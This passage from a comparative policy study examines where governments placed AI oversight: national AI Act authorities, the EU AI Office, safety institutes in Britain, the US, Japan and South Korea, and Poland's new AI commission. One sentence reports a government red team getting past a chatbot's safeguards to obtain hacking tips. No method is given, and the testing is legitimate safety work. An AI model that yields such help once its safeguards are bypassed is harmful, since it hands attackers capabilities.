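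Italy's AI law requires public bodies, with a limited exception, to carry it out with the staff and money they already have. This makes it almost impossible to create a new regulator and harder for an existing agency to hire the experts that Article 70 requires.

Using an existing body is also faster than creating a new one. Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, compared a new national agency, an existing authority and a "competence centre", a team of AI specialists inside an existing authority. A new agency could recruit specifically for this work, but it would take too long to set up for the Act's early deadlines and might know little about the industries that use AI. An existing authority would know its own industry but might neglect the others. Using Germany as their example, they favoured a competence centre at the financial regulator or the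 Bundesnetzagentur, though they expected politicians to prefer simply assigning the work to an existing agency because it was more convenient.

Relying on existing authorities may still cause delays if several want the work. According to Pinto, difficulties in dividing powers between authorities delayed France's decision for months. Spain's early start may explain why its agency is new, but not why the government attached it to a ministry.

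A government has to find specialists whichever of these designs it chooses. Data protection authorities were struggling with their existing work before they took on AI, and Drechsler and Vogiatzoglou doubt that they can manage the new tasks without more money. The two authors also report a concern that product safety authorities may take too simple a view of how AI works. The authority that looks cheapest may therefore have to rely on companies' own accounts of their systems.

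The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees AI in the EU's own institutions, shows how an existing body can adapt. Its head describes a new AI unit, organisationally separate from the data protection staff, in Wiewiórowski (2026), *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*. The supervisor moved some officers from other units and recruited others after the European Parliament helped with the budget. It is also piloting a scheme for supervised trials of AI systems, partly to learn whether it has the staff and technical capacity to run it in full.

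Budget restrictions can weaken a regulator's independence as well as its competence. A Portuguese commission proposed 20 measures in June 2026 to give regulators more institutional and financial autonomy from politicians, according to Católica Porto Business School's *The Portuguese Commission for Strengthening the Independence of Regulatory Bodies presented recommendations* (2026). The same day, the Portuguese news agency Lusa (2026) reported a warning that restrictions on funds and the need for ministers' permission could endanger independence even where the law protects appointments. An AI regulator that needs a minister's approval for each new post might be free to decide a case but lack the engineers to investigate it.

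### The AI Office inside the Commission

The EU faced a similar choice for its own oversight. The European Parliament called for a European AI agency in 2017 and 2019, and in *Foundations for the future*, Stix (2021) thought the EU was likely enough to create one within ten years that it was worth planning for. Instead, the Commission created the AI Office by its own decision in January 2024. It placed the office in its directorate-general for communications networks, content and technology, and the office uses that directorate-general's staff. Marcelin (2026) notes in *Enforcement of the AI Act* that the final Act confirmed this arrangement by defining the office as a "function" of the Commission.

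Novelli and colleagues argued that the Commission would have the most control if it kept the work itself, and less control over daily decisions if a separate agency did it. They preferred a mixture, in which a Commission department would work with one or more agencies at arm's length, because it would balance the strengths and weaknesses of the other two options.

The directorate-general also develops policy for the digital industry, a conflict of interest like the one Britain removed from food regulation. A separate agency would reduce that conflict, but EU law limits what it could do. Since *Meroni* (1958), the Court of Justice has restricted the discretion that EU institutions may hand to other bodies. The court later accepted some strong agency powers when the law defines them closely, such as the EU securities regulator's power to ban short selling in an emergency. An AI agency might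 face more legal challenges than the Commission if it had to decide, for instance, how much risk from a new model was acceptable.

Stix also argued that the starting point matters because institutions are hard to change once they exist, and governments facing an unexpected problem often use what they already have because it is quicker. The 2026 amendments followed this pattern. When lawmakers wanted more supervision at EU level, they gave the AI Office powers to inspect premises, fine companies and make their commitments binding, rather than creating an agency.

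The amendments require the office to have adequate resources but leave the amount to the EU's normal budget procedure. The office can recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules, while fines go into the general EU budget. This gives it some income tied to its work but no financial reason to impose fines. But it still depends on the Commission for most of its staff, so greater powers have not made it more independent.

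The Commission already had a department for digital policy, which explains fairly well why the AI Office was placed there. A wish for control would also explain it, and no comparable case shows which explanation is right. The EU legislators gave oversight of the EU's own institutions to an existing independent supervisor. They would have had trouble justifying letting the Commission police itself.

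### Why governments chose different inherited bodies

Existing institutions alone do not explain these choices, because countries with similar institutions chose differently. Under EU law, Germany, Italy, Spain and Lithuania had much the same bodies to choose from, including a data protection authority and a communications regulator with some protection from ministers. Lithuania chose its communications regulator, while Italy and Spain chose agencies that answer to the government. Italy had a suitable independent body, since its telecommunications regulator scored 0.71 for independence in Gilardi's 2002 study.

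The Digital Services Act allows a closer comparison, because it involves the same four countries and many of the same bodies but demands more independence. All four countries chose independent bodies to coordinate enforcement. Italy and Lithuania chose their communications regulators, Spain its competition and markets regulator, and Germany the protected office it built inside the Bundesnetzagentur. The AI Act demands less independence for ordinary uses. Under that law, Italy and Spain chose government agencies, Germany protected only part of the work, and only Lithuania used an independent regulator for everything.

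The pattern suggests that EU law determines how independent regulators are where its requirements are explicit, and that national preferences matter more where governments have a choice. But four countries are too few for a firm conclusion, and online platforms differ from AI systems. A communications regulator has experience with online content, while a cybersecurity agency may know more about testing software.

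Imitation has not yet removed these differences. Many early commentators saw the choice of the European Data Protection Supervisor for EU institutions as a hint to national governments, according to Wiewiórowski, but governments chose different kinds of bodies. They had no standard AI enforcer to copy. Imitation may explain more about the institutes that test advanced models. The first ones began under ministries, and governments that set up institutes later could copy that form along with the idea, though they may also have wanted control for their own reasons.

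Researchers could learn more by studying the bodies that governments passed over. Italy's data protection authority told parliament and the government in 2024 that it had the independence and expertise to oversee AI. The government still gave the leading roles to agencies under its own direction, so it did not choose them for lack of a willing independent candidate.

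## The view that ministers keep control of a strategic technology

Italy's government may have passed over its data protection authority because it wanted to direct AI oversight itself. On this view, AI has become too important to economic growth and national security for elected politicians to leave it to a regulator they cannot instruct. In the theories about credibility and about political opponents, governments give up control to gain something else. People who favour ministerial control think the gain is usually too small to justify the loss. All nine institutes that test advanced models began under ministries, which makes them useful cases for examining this argument.

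### Why ministers want to stay in charge

Much of the argument for ministerial control is about democracy. In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, said that if the state cannot control the technologies the country depends on, neither can the people it represents, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. Tests can estimate how much a model would help someone build a weapon, but they cannot settle how much economic growth is worth giving up to reduce that danger. Ministers can claim a mandate to decide, and voters can remove them if they decide badly.

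Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that AI's future "must be shaped by elected governments" and announced a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. President Trump holds a more personal version of this view, writing in September 2026 that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART" president, as quoted in Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

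A minister can also change a unit's tasks within days, while a regulator may have to wait for parliament to amend its statute. Another practical argument for ministerial control is that testers need secret intelligence about who is trying to misuse AI. The UK's AI Security Institute recruits from the intelligence agencies and works with them on emerging threats, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. In October 2025 its new interim director was Adam Beaumont, the former AI chief of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, according to Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun*. However, a body outside a ministry can also work with secret material. Britain's Investigatory Powers Commissioner is independent of ministers and inspects the intelligence agencies.

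A further argument is that testers need companies' cooperation more than legal independence from ministers. Suppose that early testing saves a developer 10 because it can fix flaws before release. If the tester can also impose penalties, and there is a 20% chance that its findings lead to a fine of 60, the expected fine of 12 exceeds the saving, so the developer will not volunteer its model. A law could force it to hand the model over, but its engineers might then give only the help the law requires.

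This is a reason to separate testing from punishment, but not to put testing under a minister. An independent institute that cannot impose penalties would look just as safe to a developer, and might look safer if the developer fears that a ministry will pass the company's secrets to officials who write rules or award contracts.

### How the British institute works without a statute

Rishi Sunak's government founded the British institute inside the science department in November 2023. It has an annual budget of about £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The October 2026 budget added £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

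The institute depends on informal relations with developers. One of its teams recently took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot and obtain hacking tips. The team shares such results with the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. When Anthropic restricted access to its Mythos model in April 2026 because of the model's hacking abilities, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to get access, according to The Indian Express. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

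In May 2026 the government told the House of Commons that the institute was one of the only labs in the world to have worked with every frontier company before release, according to Westminster Brief. The institute lost that access in September. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model, and the Cabinet Office replied that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra only the week before, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. The White House then asked American developers to keep new models from the institute until US agencies had finished their own reviews. *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that access returned after 17 days. By mid-October the institute was testing again, on models including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping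 New AI Security Plans*.

The episode weakens the argument from cooperation, because a company can be willing to share a model and still give way to its own government. A British statute might not have helped much either. Most of the leading developers are based in the United States or China, beyond the reach of British law, although Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain. The dispute was between two governments, and a prime minister can raise it with a president more easily than a regulator can.

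Ministers have also changed the institute twice. In February 2025 the government renamed it from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute, according to a note on Ilott and Leung's *Our First Year*. Professional Security reported that Peter Kyle, the minister responsible, said its work "won't change" but spoke of a "renewed focus" on hostile uses of AI. When Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he abolished the science department and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*.

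The move put the institute closer to the prime minister and did not need a new law. Ian Hogarth, who chairs the institute, warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random, according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. This is a serious risk for a body that relies mainly on staff who could earn more in industry. Ministers value the freedom to change course, but it exposes the institute to a loss of staff that a statute might have prevented.

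### Proposals to give Britain a regulator

An earlier British government promised to make the institute a statutory body, according to the campaign group ControlAI. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* notes that the promised AI bill had still not appeared in September 2026. ControlAI wants the institute to become an "independent AI regulator" under the science department. That wording doesn't settle whether the department could give the institute orders. If it could, the institute would be an attached agency with powers rather than an independent regulator.

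Two parliamentary committees have since asked for a different approach. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single independent body, set up by statute, that could write codes of practice and penalise AI companies, according to ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. In November, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in British safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to see models before release, make developers report incidents or stop a dangerous deployment.

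Under the MPs' proposal, ministers would decide which risks society should accept, the existing institute would supply technical evidence, and a new statutory regulator, separate from the institute, would enforce the requirements. The regulator could pause high-risk training, prohibit a deployment or suspend a service, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. Even these critics of the present system would therefore leave the most political decision to ministers and testing to a government institute.

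The government has been more cautious. In October Narayan proposed amending a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament so that serious AI incidents and near misses could be identified and reported. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, objected that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. Neither those plans nor the new Cabinet committee would establish the AI Security Institute in law.

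### The American centre and the Super Intelligence Force

The executive branch under President Biden created the American counterpart in November 2023, also as an AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology, an agency of the Commerce Department. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An executive order of 29 September 2026 adopted "super intelligence" as the official term for AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. By late November the Associated Press was calling the body the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

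A body's name is a poor guide to which tests it runs. Its budget is a better guide to its priority. The American body receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of what the British institute gets, although most of the developers the American body tests are from the US. Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reported that its head, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months in the job.

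On 4 October 2026 Trump put a new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, above the existing arrangements. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). It reports to the president and the White House chief of staff, and has 120 days to assess the risks and opportunities of AI and recommend what the federal government should do. Its charter calls for improvements "under existing authorities", according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The force will also examine whether the law should require AI laboratories to report security breaches and attempts to bypass safeguards.

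The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* points out that Trump did not say what powers the force would have. Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high". If delay is dangerous, a body that could halt a model against the president's wishes looks like a threat to security. Clayton also expects oversight to develop through discussion with companies, six of which had already signed a "constitution" for policing their own technology.

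Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, is one of the force's three vice-chairs. The president can now dismiss the commission's members at will. Ferguson's appointment shows how the president can bring a formerly independent regulator into a programme run from the White House without changing the law that created the regulator.

Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the initiative had no durable strategy backed by Congress. In July, Trahan and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, had introduced a bill to let the government suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would give the executive far more power over developers than a task force can. Separate proposals for an agency outside the Commerce Department aim to make oversight independent of the president, which the bill alone would not do.

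### Japan, South Korea and China

Japan's AI safety institute opened in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, which answers to the economy ministry. Officials from several other ministries help steer the institute. The agency has its own statute, but the institute exists by government decision and cannot penalise anyone. It publishes guides on how to evaluate AI systems and simulate attacks on them. Because many Japanese companies treat official guidance almost as an order, the government may feel little need to give the institute legal powers.

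South Korea's institute followed in November 2024, at the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, a public laboratory under the science ministry. The country's general AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the science minister run a safety institute. The institute supplies research, while the ministry decides whether to investigate companies, order them to correct violations or fine them up to 30 million won (roughly $20,000).

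| Country | Parent body | Legal basis of the testing body | Who could act on a dangerous finding | Changes since it opened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Cabinet Office | Government decision | The developer, voluntarily; other regulators within their own laws | New name in 2025, new department in 2026 |
| United States | National Institute of Standards and Technology | Executive action | The developer, voluntarily; federal agencies within existing powers | New names in 2025 and 2026 |
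| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Government decision | The developer, often after ministry guidance | Same name and parent |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | The AI law lets the science minister run it | The science ministry, within the AI law | Same name and parent |

Britain and the United States both renamed their institutes within months of a change of governing party. South Korea's presidency also passed to a rival party, in June 2025, but its institute kept its name and parent organisation. New ministers can easily change a body under their control, but they do not always want to. The South Korean institute also had a legal basis by then, in an AI law that parliament had passed in December 2024 but that had not yet taken effect.

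The choice between an independent regulator and a ministry barely arises in China. The Cyberspace Administration, which leads the regulation of generative AI, is both a state body and an office of the Communist Party. Companies must pass a security assessment before they launch many public AI services. Chinese agencies compete for this work, and a network of institutes studies AI safety, but all of them are under the party's authority. A Chinese regulator could have great technical skill and strong powers without being independent in the sense used here.

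### Promoting and policing the same industry

The best-known objection to ministerial control is that one ministry cannot both promote an industry and regulate it. Suppose testers find a serious flaw in a company's model a week before the company announces a large new data centre. The minister benefits from the announcement now, while any harm from the flaw may come years later, under a different minister. Officials can ask for another round of tests, soften the summary or let the company choose when to publish, all without ordering the testers to hide anything.

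Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, part of a bill introduced in 2022, would have let the industry minister appoint a senior official in the ministry as AI and data commissioner. The commissioner would have helped the minister enforce the law, so the official policing AI companies would have worked for the minister responsible for helping them grow. The bill lapsed in January 2025, when the prime minister ended the parliamentary session.

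Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped to develop modern AI, told Parliament that the industry ministry has "an innovation mission", while AI also raises questions of harm, national security and foreign affairs, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. Bengio did not know how best to arrange the work but thought it healthier if the organisation responsible were not "under a single particular ministry".

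A government could meet Bengio's objection without creating an independent regulator, by giving oversight to several ministries jointly or to one with no stake in the industry's growth. Ministers could still stop an investigation, but this would be harder for those with the most to gain from it.

Canada has since appointed a minister for AI and opened a testing institute inside a ministry, but it has no general AI law. According to another transcript on openparliament.ca, an MP asked witnesses how to "insulate our AI oversight as a country from political cycles" now that the job of AI minister could change or disappear with each cabinet. The lapse of the bill removed the enforcer that had a conflict of interest but did not replace it. Critics who reject a ministry because they want something better may therefore end up with no enforcement.

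Britain's reorganisation did not remove the conflict either. The Cabinet Office is now responsible for the testing institute, AI strategy and spreading AI through the public sector. It also shares control of a £500 million fund that invests in British AI companies, as Raconteur reports. Narayan serves in both the Cabinet Office and the business department, which has taken over AI regulation. One minister therefore has reasons both to want British AI companies to succeed and to want to hear about problems with the models they build or depend on.

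The institute could acquire commercial interests. Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that it help British companies that test and certify AI become trusted suppliers, and help set the requirements for sensitive government work. This might produce more good testers and would make the institute less dependent on early access to American models. But an institute responsible for building up British testing companies would find it awkward to report that their tests were poor.

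Ministers reply that promotion and safety support each other. In evidence published by the UK Parliament, Narayan told a committee that the country will benefit from AI only if people adopt it with trust. That is probably right over many years, since a disaster would set back the whole industry. It is less convincing for a single decision, because a delayed release hurts the company and the minister immediately, while the benefit of public trust is spread across the industry and over time.

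### What accountability requires

Supporters of ministries have a stronger argument about accountability. If an independent regulator allows a dangerous model onto the market, voters cannot remove its head, and a minister can say that someone else made the decision. If a ministry makes the same mistake, parliament knows whom to question. In November 2026 Burnham answered for the government's AI policy before the Liaison Committee, where the chairs of the Commons committees question the prime minister.

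Rost (2026), in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, takes three conditions for accountability from the political scientist Mark Bovens. Others must be able to see what someone has done, require an explanation and impose consequences. Rost applies these conditions to AI systems and the firms behind them, but they are also useful for judging ministers. Ministers in a parliamentary democracy can clearly be made to explain themselves and face consequences. It is harder for MPs to see what a minister has done, because the British institute's staff work under strict non-disclosure agreements and MPs cannot question a minister about a test result they have never heard of.

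The institute's letter to Burnham warned that AI capabilities could advance faster than anyone's ability to control them, and that existing safety techniques had "significant limitations", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. A unit under ministers evidently felt able to give the prime minister alarming advice. But the public read the letter because Burnham, who was then calling for an international agreement on AI safety, asked the institute to publish it. A prime minister who wanted to play down the danger could have kept it private.

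Independent regulators are also accountable. Parliamentary committees can question their heads, courts can overturn their decisions, and legislatures can rewrite their statutes. They are less accountable than ministers for value judgements, but perhaps more accountable for individual cases, because a written decision by a named official is easier to challenge than an informal call from a minister's office. The British MPs' proposal to let ministers set the limits and a regulator enforce them roughly reflects this division. It would still need a rule on publishing evidence, so that ministers could not base the limits on evidence nobody else had seen.

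### Control, or no law to enforce?

The testing institutes might sit in ministries because governments wanted to set them up quickly, rather than because ministers wanted control. A government can create an institute inside a department without legislation, but without a statute the institute cannot be formally independent, whatever ministers intend. If this explanation is right, the institutes will become independent, or hand over to independent regulators, once there is a law for them to enforce.

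South Korea is the best available test of this explanation, and it counts against it. Its law includes penalties, yet both enforcement and testing remain under the science ministry. The EU's AI Office and Hungary's enterprise minister also have a law to enforce. In each case, lawmakers could have created an independent enforcer but did not, although existing institutions and the wish to save money may have influenced them as much as the wish for control.

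A body can also be worth making independent even if it cannot impose penalties. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents and can only make recommendations, yet Congress separated it from the transport department in the 1970s so that it could criticise that department freely. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility produces economic forecasts and has no power to give orders. Ministers set it up in 2010 because people suspected the Treasury of making forecasts to suit the government, and Parliament established it in law the following year. People could similarly suspect AI testers of producing results to suit the government.

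Both of those bodies began with close ties to a ministry, so an institute's starting point is weak evidence of what its founders wanted in the long run. How long it stays there is better evidence. The British institute has gone three years without a statute, under governments of both main parties and despite a promise to legislate. That looks like a preference for control, but there are other possible explanations. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) traces a British habit, going back to 2018, of relying on existing regulators and avoiding new rules for AI. Ministers may also have feared that requiring access by law would offend the US government or the developers.

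Ministers' conduct since the institutes opened reveals more than the decisions to found them. The White House decided which foreign testers could see American models, Burnham moved an institute in his first days in office, and the Trump administration put an intelligence chief in charge of AI policy. Each step was easier because no statute stood in the way. These steps show that governments have come to value control, so they are less likely to give it up, even if they originally had it because there was no law.

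A British bill would distinguish between the two explanations more clearly than any evidence so far. If oversight has stayed in government because there is no law, ministers who legislate should not object to a regulator they cannot instruct. If ministers want control, they will accept new powers over developers but try to keep a right to direct the regulator or overrule it on national security grounds.

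## How Poland created an independent commission staffed by a ministry

Poland's AI law took effect on 11 August 2026. It made Poland the first of the eighteen countries to create a new independent regulator for AI, the Commission on Development and Safety of AI (KRiBSI in Polish). But employees of the digital ministry do the commission's daily work. The government published the drafts of the law and letters between ministries, so outsiders can trace who asked for each part of this arrangement.

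### The dispute between two ministries

The digital ministry opened a consultation on its first draft on 16 October 2024 (Digital Policy Alert, *Parliament adopted Act on Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026). The Polish Chamber of Commerce thought the draft did not suit the state of the market (*Opinia Krajowej Izby Gospodarczej do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji*, 2024). The IT industry's chamber, PIIT, wanted a more professional commission, with some members chosen by businesses, scientists and non-governmental organisations (*Stanowisko do projektu ustawy o systemach sztucznej inteligencji (UC71)*, 2025).

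By September 2025 the ministry had a detailed plan, which interface has reconstructed from the drafts and letters. The commission would have its own bureau, legally separate from any ministry, with 100 staff by 2027 and a cost of 448 million zloty (about €105 million) over ten years. The ministry argued that the AI Act requires national authorities to act independently, and that Poland has so few AI specialists that several regulators would compete for the same people. The shortage of specialists, an argument also familiar from bank supervision, supports having one authority but doesn't show that it must be new, because an existing regulator could hire the same specialists.

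The finance ministry objected that the AI Act did not require a new body with its own place in the state budget. In September it suggested a unit inside the digital ministry, and in November it suggested putting the commission inside the telecommunications regulator, much as Lithuania had done. The digital ministry opposed using the telecommunications regulator and gave the cabinet's standing committee two drafts to choose from, one with the separate bureau and one with the commission's staff in the digital ministry.

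According to Gazeta Prawna's *Komisja ds. AI będzie niezależną jednostką, obsługiwaną w ramach MC*, deputy digital minister Dariusz Standerski argued for the bureau, saying that an office inside the ministry was "not real independence". After the plan for an office inside the ministry prevailed, he defended it as a compromise and promised that the staff would answer neither to the minister nor to the director general, who manages the ministry's civil servants.

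The January 2026 draft gave the commission's chair sole authority over personnel in the new unit, but the 23 February draft returned that authority to the director general, who only has to cooperate with the chair. The compromise also cut the planned cost to about 278 million zloty (€65 million) and staff to 70. Since interface describes the 70 as expert posts, some of the saving probably came from sharing the ministry's support staff. The planned staff is still more than twice the roughly 30 people who worked at Spain's AESIA in mid-2025.

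### What the final statute protects

*Ustawa o systemach sztucznej inteligencji* (2026), published in Dziennik Ustaw, Poland's official journal of laws, gives the commission's chair strong protection. The Sejm, the lower house, elects the chair for five years with the Senate's consent, and nobody may serve more than two terms. The Sejm can dismiss the chair only for reasons on a closed list, such as a criminal conviction, a long illness or a breach of the conflict-of-interest rules. For such a breach, it also needs a request from the Social Council for AI, an advisory body whose members the commission chooses.

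The chair appoints two deputies after an open competition. The other four members come from the competition authority, the financial supervisor, the broadcasting council and the telecommunications regulator, which each choose one. Decisions need a simple majority with at least five members present, and the chair's side wins a tie. If the chair and deputies vote together, they therefore lose only when all four of the others vote against them, because one absence or abstention among the four leaves at most a 3–3 tie.

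The commission has much less control over its staff and money. Its inspectors must be employees of the ministry unit. By law they are independent when they act for the commission, and only the commission can issue decisions on violations. But an inspector whose employment is handled by the digital ministry's director general might have to investigate a system that the ministry has promoted. The chair's salary comes from the minister's part of the budget. If the chair dies or the Sejm dismisses the chair, the minister chooses which deputy fills in. On Gilardi's index, the commission would score well on the questions about its head and poorly on those about finance and staff.

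The statute caps spending at a total of 248 million zloty from 2026 to 2035. The earlier estimate of 278 million probably covered eleven budget years instead of ten, since the caps grow by about 3% a year and one more year at that rate would add almost 31 million, bringing the total to 278 million. Parliament therefore seems to have left the budget much as it was rather than cutting it further. The minister monitors the caps, and the chair has to reduce costs if the commission risks exceeding them.

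A staff shortage could affect how the commission applies the law. For 150 zloty (about €35), a company can ask how the rules apply to its system and receive an opinion that binds the commission. If the commission does not answer within 30 days, or 60 in complicated cases, the company's own interpretation counts as the official opinion. The ministry could therefore weaken enforcement by filling vacancies slowly, without giving the commission any instructions.

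Fines go to the state budget. An earlier draft would have used them to fund the commission. As Hajduk points out in *Unfinished Architecture*, this would have made the commission less dependent on the ministry but given it a reason to prefer fines to other remedies.

Hajduk also criticises the treatment of the data protection authority. The first draft gave it a seat on the commission, but later versions reduced it to a cooperating body without a vote, which the authority called inadequate in July 2025. The authority's absence matters because the commission, as Poland's only market surveillance authority, oversees AI in policing and migration, where the AI Act sets a stricter standard of independence. Poland could struggle to show that the commission meets that standard, because the commission has no staff or budget of its own and the statute sets no term for the four members from other regulators.

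### Agreement on the law, less on the chair

The Sejm passed the bill on 11 June 2026 by 421 votes to 3, with 18 abstentions, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Obywatele będą mogli skarżyć łamanie przepisów o AI. Sejm przyjął ustawę* (2026). Some of the disagreement was about penalties. According to a Sejm list of amendments, Konfederacja, a right-wing opposition party, wanted companies that quickly corrected a violation to get up to 90% off their fines. The final limit on these reductions is 50%.

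Most of the Senate's 25 amendments corrected the drafting, but a few affected independence. Senat (2026) explains that the bill, as worded, promised independence to contractors working for the commission but not to the ministry's own employees, so the Senate added them. The Senate also removed a requirement for the chair to file asset declarations with the digital minister, because another article already named the prime minister as the recipient. A third amendment made dismissal slightly easier by treating the Senate as consenting if it doesn't respond within a month. All three changes are in the final statute.

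President Karol Nawrocki, an opponent of the government, signed the law on 24 July, according to Spider's Web's *Polska powołuje "policję od AI". Nadchodzą kontrole i gigantyczne kary* (2026). He could have vetoed it, but the Sejm can override a veto with three-fifths of the votes, and 95% of voting deputies had supported the bill in June.

The choice of chair was more divisive. On 11 September, the only candidate was Pamela Krzypkowska, who was still a deputy director in the digital ministry (Łozińska, *Kto pokieruje polskim nadzorem nad sztuczną inteligencją?*, 2026). A year earlier, the ministry's assessment of the bill had listed her as the official responsible for it (Ministerstwo Cyfryzacji, *Ocena skutków regulacji*, 2025). Non-governmental organisations had campaigned successfully for a public hearing (OKO.press, *Państwowa Komisja ds. AI*), where their representatives asked her about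 the regulator's independence (Rzeczpospolita, *Pierwsze kontrole sztucznej inteligencji już w planie*, 2026).

On 18 September the Sejm elected her by 271 votes to 24, with 140 abstentions. She had the support of 62% of the deputies who took part, compared with 95% for the law. Rzeczpospolita (2026) notes that at the ministry she had been in charge of Poland's national language model, PLLuM, and of setting up two AI computing centres. Before that she had worked at Microsoft. Few people can know the law better, but she may have to judge systems built on a model she once managed. She told senators that protecting citizens and supporting innovation were compatible, and that she wanted to start by inspecting banned systems that assess employees' emotions and apps that create fake nude images.

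Complaints were arriving by the end of September, according to Rzeczpospolita's *Szefowa Komisji ds. AI* (2026). By early November the commission had held its first meeting, opened its online services and invited nominations for the Social Council, as KRiBSI announced on its website. Its powers to inspect and fine had begun only on 28 October, so it had almost no enforcement record to show how independent it was in practice.

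The commission may also be easy to block at first. The Social Council must send a representative to the panel that selects candidates for deputy chair, so on a plain reading the first deputies cannot take office until the council exists. Without deputies, the commission has only the five members it needs to make a decision, and any of the four from other regulators could block a decision by staying away.

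### What each explanation can account for

Budgets and EU law explain much of why Poland created an independent commission staffed by a ministry. The separate bureau was dropped because the finance ministry objected, and the AI Act gave the digital ministry a reason to insist on independence in the statute. The government's explanatory memorandum, Sejm's *Uzasadnienie*, describes the law's purpose as setting up supervision that complies with the Act. The idea that governments simply build on existing institutions does not fit this case. The finance ministry had recommended using the telecommunications regulator as the cheaper solution, but Poland created a new commission and gave existing regulators four seats on it.

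The pressure to put the commission's staff in the digital ministry came from the finance ministry, which wanted to save money. The digital minister's deputy had argued publicly against it. The minister's control over the staff was at first a side effect of this budget dispute, though someone who read only the final statute might conclude that the minister had demanded it.

Two later decisions fit the wish for control better. When the digital ministry had to offer an alternative to the bureau, it offered itself rather than an existing independent regulator. The director general then regained authority over personnel after the government had agreed to house the staff in the ministry, so this change saved no obvious money. But the change also has a more ordinary explanation, since Polish civil service law normally gives directors general these powers and officials who commented on the draft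 may have disliked an exception. Ministers also kept direct control where they probably cared about it most, since the prime minister or the minister coordinating the intelligence services oversees those services' use of AI.

The theory about political opponents can explain why the chair is protected. The next parliamentary election is due in autumn 2027, and the chair's term runs until 2031. A government that expected to lose might want an official it knew to stay in charge of AI oversight. But the next government will also take over the digital ministry, including the commission's staff and much of the control over its money. A government mainly worried about its successors would have had good reason to pay for the separate bureau, but this government decided against it.

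The June vote is also hard to reconcile with Moe's version of the theory, in which opponents resist a regulator they will not be able to direct. It looks more like the bargain between rivals that Strausz describes, especially as the parties then disagreed about who should lead the commission, but no published exchange shows them bargaining over its independence. Opposition deputies may have voted for the bill because EU law required Poland to name an authority and the deadline had passed ten months earlier.

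The idea that independence serves as a credible promise to investors gets the least support. Companies can rely on the commission's binding opinions, which the government justified as a source of legal certainty, but a ministry could issue them too, as tax authorities do in many countries. Digital minister Krzysztof Gawkowski defended the law in the Sejm mainly as a way for Poland to develop its own technology and win an economic race. The IT chamber had asked for a say in choosing the commission's members, which would have given companies more influence over the regulator. Parliament let business groups nominate candidates for the Social Council, whose advice the commission can ignore.

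A single case cannot show how often any of these motives decides the outcome elsewhere, and the letters contain only the reasons that ministries were willing to give each other. The digital ministry might have cited EU law because it valued independence, or because it wanted to sponsor a new institution with 100 employees. But the Polish case shows why it is risky to infer a government's wishes from its laws. Two ministries in the same government wanted different regulators, and a cabinet committee chose between drafts. Researchers comparing countries who record only that the final commission is independent would mistake this compromise for the government's preference.

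## Whether veto players and polarisation predict the national choices

The theories about veto players and polarisation are claims about many countries, so a single case such as Poland cannot settle them. If they are right, how hard a country's laws are to change and how divided its politics is should predict where it put AI oversight. A rough comparison of nine countries gives mixed results. Governments made up of more parties chose more independent enforcers, which is the opposite of what the theory about reassuring investors predicts, but this finding about veto players depends on a few debatable classifications. Polarisation hardly predicts the choice, since Poland and Hungary, the most polarised of the nine, chose differently.

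### Statistical studies of AI policy

The closest statistical studies explain how much AI policy governments produce, rather than who enforces it. In *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others*, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) analysed 385 AI bills from the 50 US states. They sorted the bills by whether they aimed to protect individuals, make information more trustworthy or govern AI more broadly. For each state, they also recorded the population's age, income and poverty, the governor's party and the party voters favoured.

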